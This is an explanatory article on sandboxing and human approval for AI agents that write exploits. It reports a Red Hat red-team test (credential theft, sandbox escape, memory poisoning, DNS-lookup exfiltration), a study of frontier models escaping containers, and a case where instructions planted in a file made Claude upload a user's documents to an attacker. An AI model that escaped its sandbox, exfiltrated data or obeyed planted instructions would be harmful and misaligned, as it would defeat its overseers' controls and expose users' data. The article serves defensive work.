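In May 2026 Red Hat published a test of containment around an agent whose model had been modified to refuse nothing. The tester had first tried ordinary models, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt, so the other safeguards had nothing to stop. The tester then sent 91 prompts to the modified model at each of three levels of hardening.

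At the lowest level, the agent ran its tools on the same machine that held its passwords and keys. The next level moved the tools into a separate container without those secrets and restricted its network access. The highest level added a classifier that checked each prompt for attempts to override the model's instructions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with a range where Red Hat used several tests for one category.

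| Type of attack | No controls | Container and network limits | Classifier added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking control of the wider cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Disguised instructions | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing the agent's tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Planting false memories for later sessions | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

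Moving the tools away from the secrets ended credential theft, and the network limits ended attacks on the cluster. The classifier stopped the remaining disguised instructions and escape attempts but missed harmful requests in plain words. Nothing reliably stopped planted memories, because the agent is supposed to write to its own memory. A disposable machine would remove that problem for an exploit-writing tool if no memory carries over between runs.

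The network limits allowed name lookups to any server, and the tester used them to send out a file's contents. A block on outbound traffic therefore has to cover name lookups as well. Restricting lookups to the platform's own name servers closed this route.

Red Hat sells the platform it tested, and one employee designed and ran the test. The 91 prompts covered 15 separate tests, or about six each, so a single prompt could move a result by about 17 percentage points. The apparent increases at the highest level may each come from a single prompt. The fall in credential theft from at least half to zero is easier to believe, because the secrets were no longer there to steal.

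### How much does human approval add?

PenTest2.0 requires a person to approve every command that its blacklist allows. How often that person misses a harmful command depends on what the approval prompt shows and how many prompts came before it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and says they paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the 93% isn't a miss rate.

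Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured something closer to a miss rate. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven actions, and 12 of 34 approved permanently deleting a work file. Some may have been happy with the extra actions, such as a phone call to the airport that 88% allowed. Excluding that call, the approval rate was still 32%.

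For another group, a model reviewed each action first. It correctly sent all seven out-of-scope actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions that came back to them. A builder who wants no reverse shells should therefore set that rule to "never" rather than "ask".

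Developers understand commands better than Yan's participants, but they don't always read them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't treat them as consent to similar actions in future.

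Reading the approval prompt may not help much either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some had both problems). An exploit-writing tool's prompt would also be uninformative if it showed only the command that starts the script.

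Asking a human reviewer to approve more actions can make the tool less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action, until they catch only 20% of dangerous ones. When the guard sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. This pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan did not test real people, so the exact figures mean little.

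Human approval is probably most useful for rare decisions, such as adding a target, opening a network connection or making an exception for a deletion test. Containment lets reviewers save their attention for these because it makes routine runs safe enough to go ahead without a prompt. When Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%.

### Testing on a copy of the target

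Some exploits can do harm before any payload runs. An attack that corrupts a program's memory often crashes the program on the first few attempts, and if the target is a live server, each crash is an outage. *Automation-Exploit* (Andreucci and Castiglione, 2026) reduces this risk by having the model develop the exploit against a copy of the target.

The tool needs the target's program file to build a copy of the target in a container. It sends the same set of harmless and malformed messages to the copy and the real target, and accepts the copy only if the responses match. The model then revises its exploit against the copy. After a crash, the tool records what went wrong and starts a fresh copy. The tool tries the exploit on the real target only after it works reliably on the copy, and only once.

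In two of the test scenarios, 14 crashes occurred on the copies instead of the target. Preparing the copies took 29.5 minutes, which was 2.9% of the total time across eight scenarios, but nearer 8% of the time for the three that used a copy. Andreucci and Castiglione tested the method only on laboratory machines, not on a production system.

Testing on a copy first protects the target from unstable code but not from a dangerous payload. A destructive command that works on the copy will also work on the real system, so the final attempt should still carry only a harmless proof. The copy also shares the host's kernel, so kernel flaws can't be tested safely on it. A defender checking a patch can often skip the final attempt, because the result on an accurate copy already shows whether the patch works.

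### Where containment can fail

Containers offer less protection than they appear to. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break out of containers with deliberately added weaknesses. The 18 tasks ranged from common configuration mistakes to known kernel flaws. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded on 40% of attempts at the middle difficulty level and never at the two hardest levels. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once on every task.

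These results show that a capable model is likely to find a hole in a container if there is one. Every container tested had a known hole, so the results don't show how often a patched and correctly configured one would fail. Marchand and colleagues call plain Docker isolation insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it. Their tests used this arrangement but did not include attempts to escape the virtual machine.

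Stronger models are also more likely to write exploits that neither the model nor the rules recognise as dangerous, so the runs that most need a sandbox may also be the most able to damage it. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues attribute this to the model's destructive exploits.

In Anthropic's experience, the established isolation software held up, and the parts Anthropic had built itself were the weak point. Cowork's network filter permitted connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Instructions planted in a file got Claude to upload the user's documents through that permitted address to an attacker's account. Anthropic now also checks whose account each request uses. Permitting an address in effect permits every function available there, so permitting a test copy is much safer than permitting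 a large public service.

Isolation can also make activity harder to monitor. Companies' security software couldn't inspect the inside of Cowork's virtual machine, and the event logs that Anthropic offers instead arrive after the fact. In an exploit test, the launcher can partly compensate by recording network traffic and results from outside the machine.

Some legitimate tests need a network. Andreucci and Castiglione note that commercial tools often prove access with a harmless name lookup to a server the tester controls. That lookup fails on an isolated machine, so the tool could wrongly report that the patch works. The builder can provide a stand-in name server on the test network to record the lookup without passing it on.

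Other flaws exist only in hosted services that nobody outside the provider can install, so the test has to touch the live system. The exploit can still run on a disposable machine, but discarding that machine won't undo damage to the service. The defender then needs the owner's permission, network access limited to a single address, a token that can't delete anything, and backups that the token can't reach. PocketOS lacked the last two. Such tests should be rare enough for a person to read the whole script before approving it.
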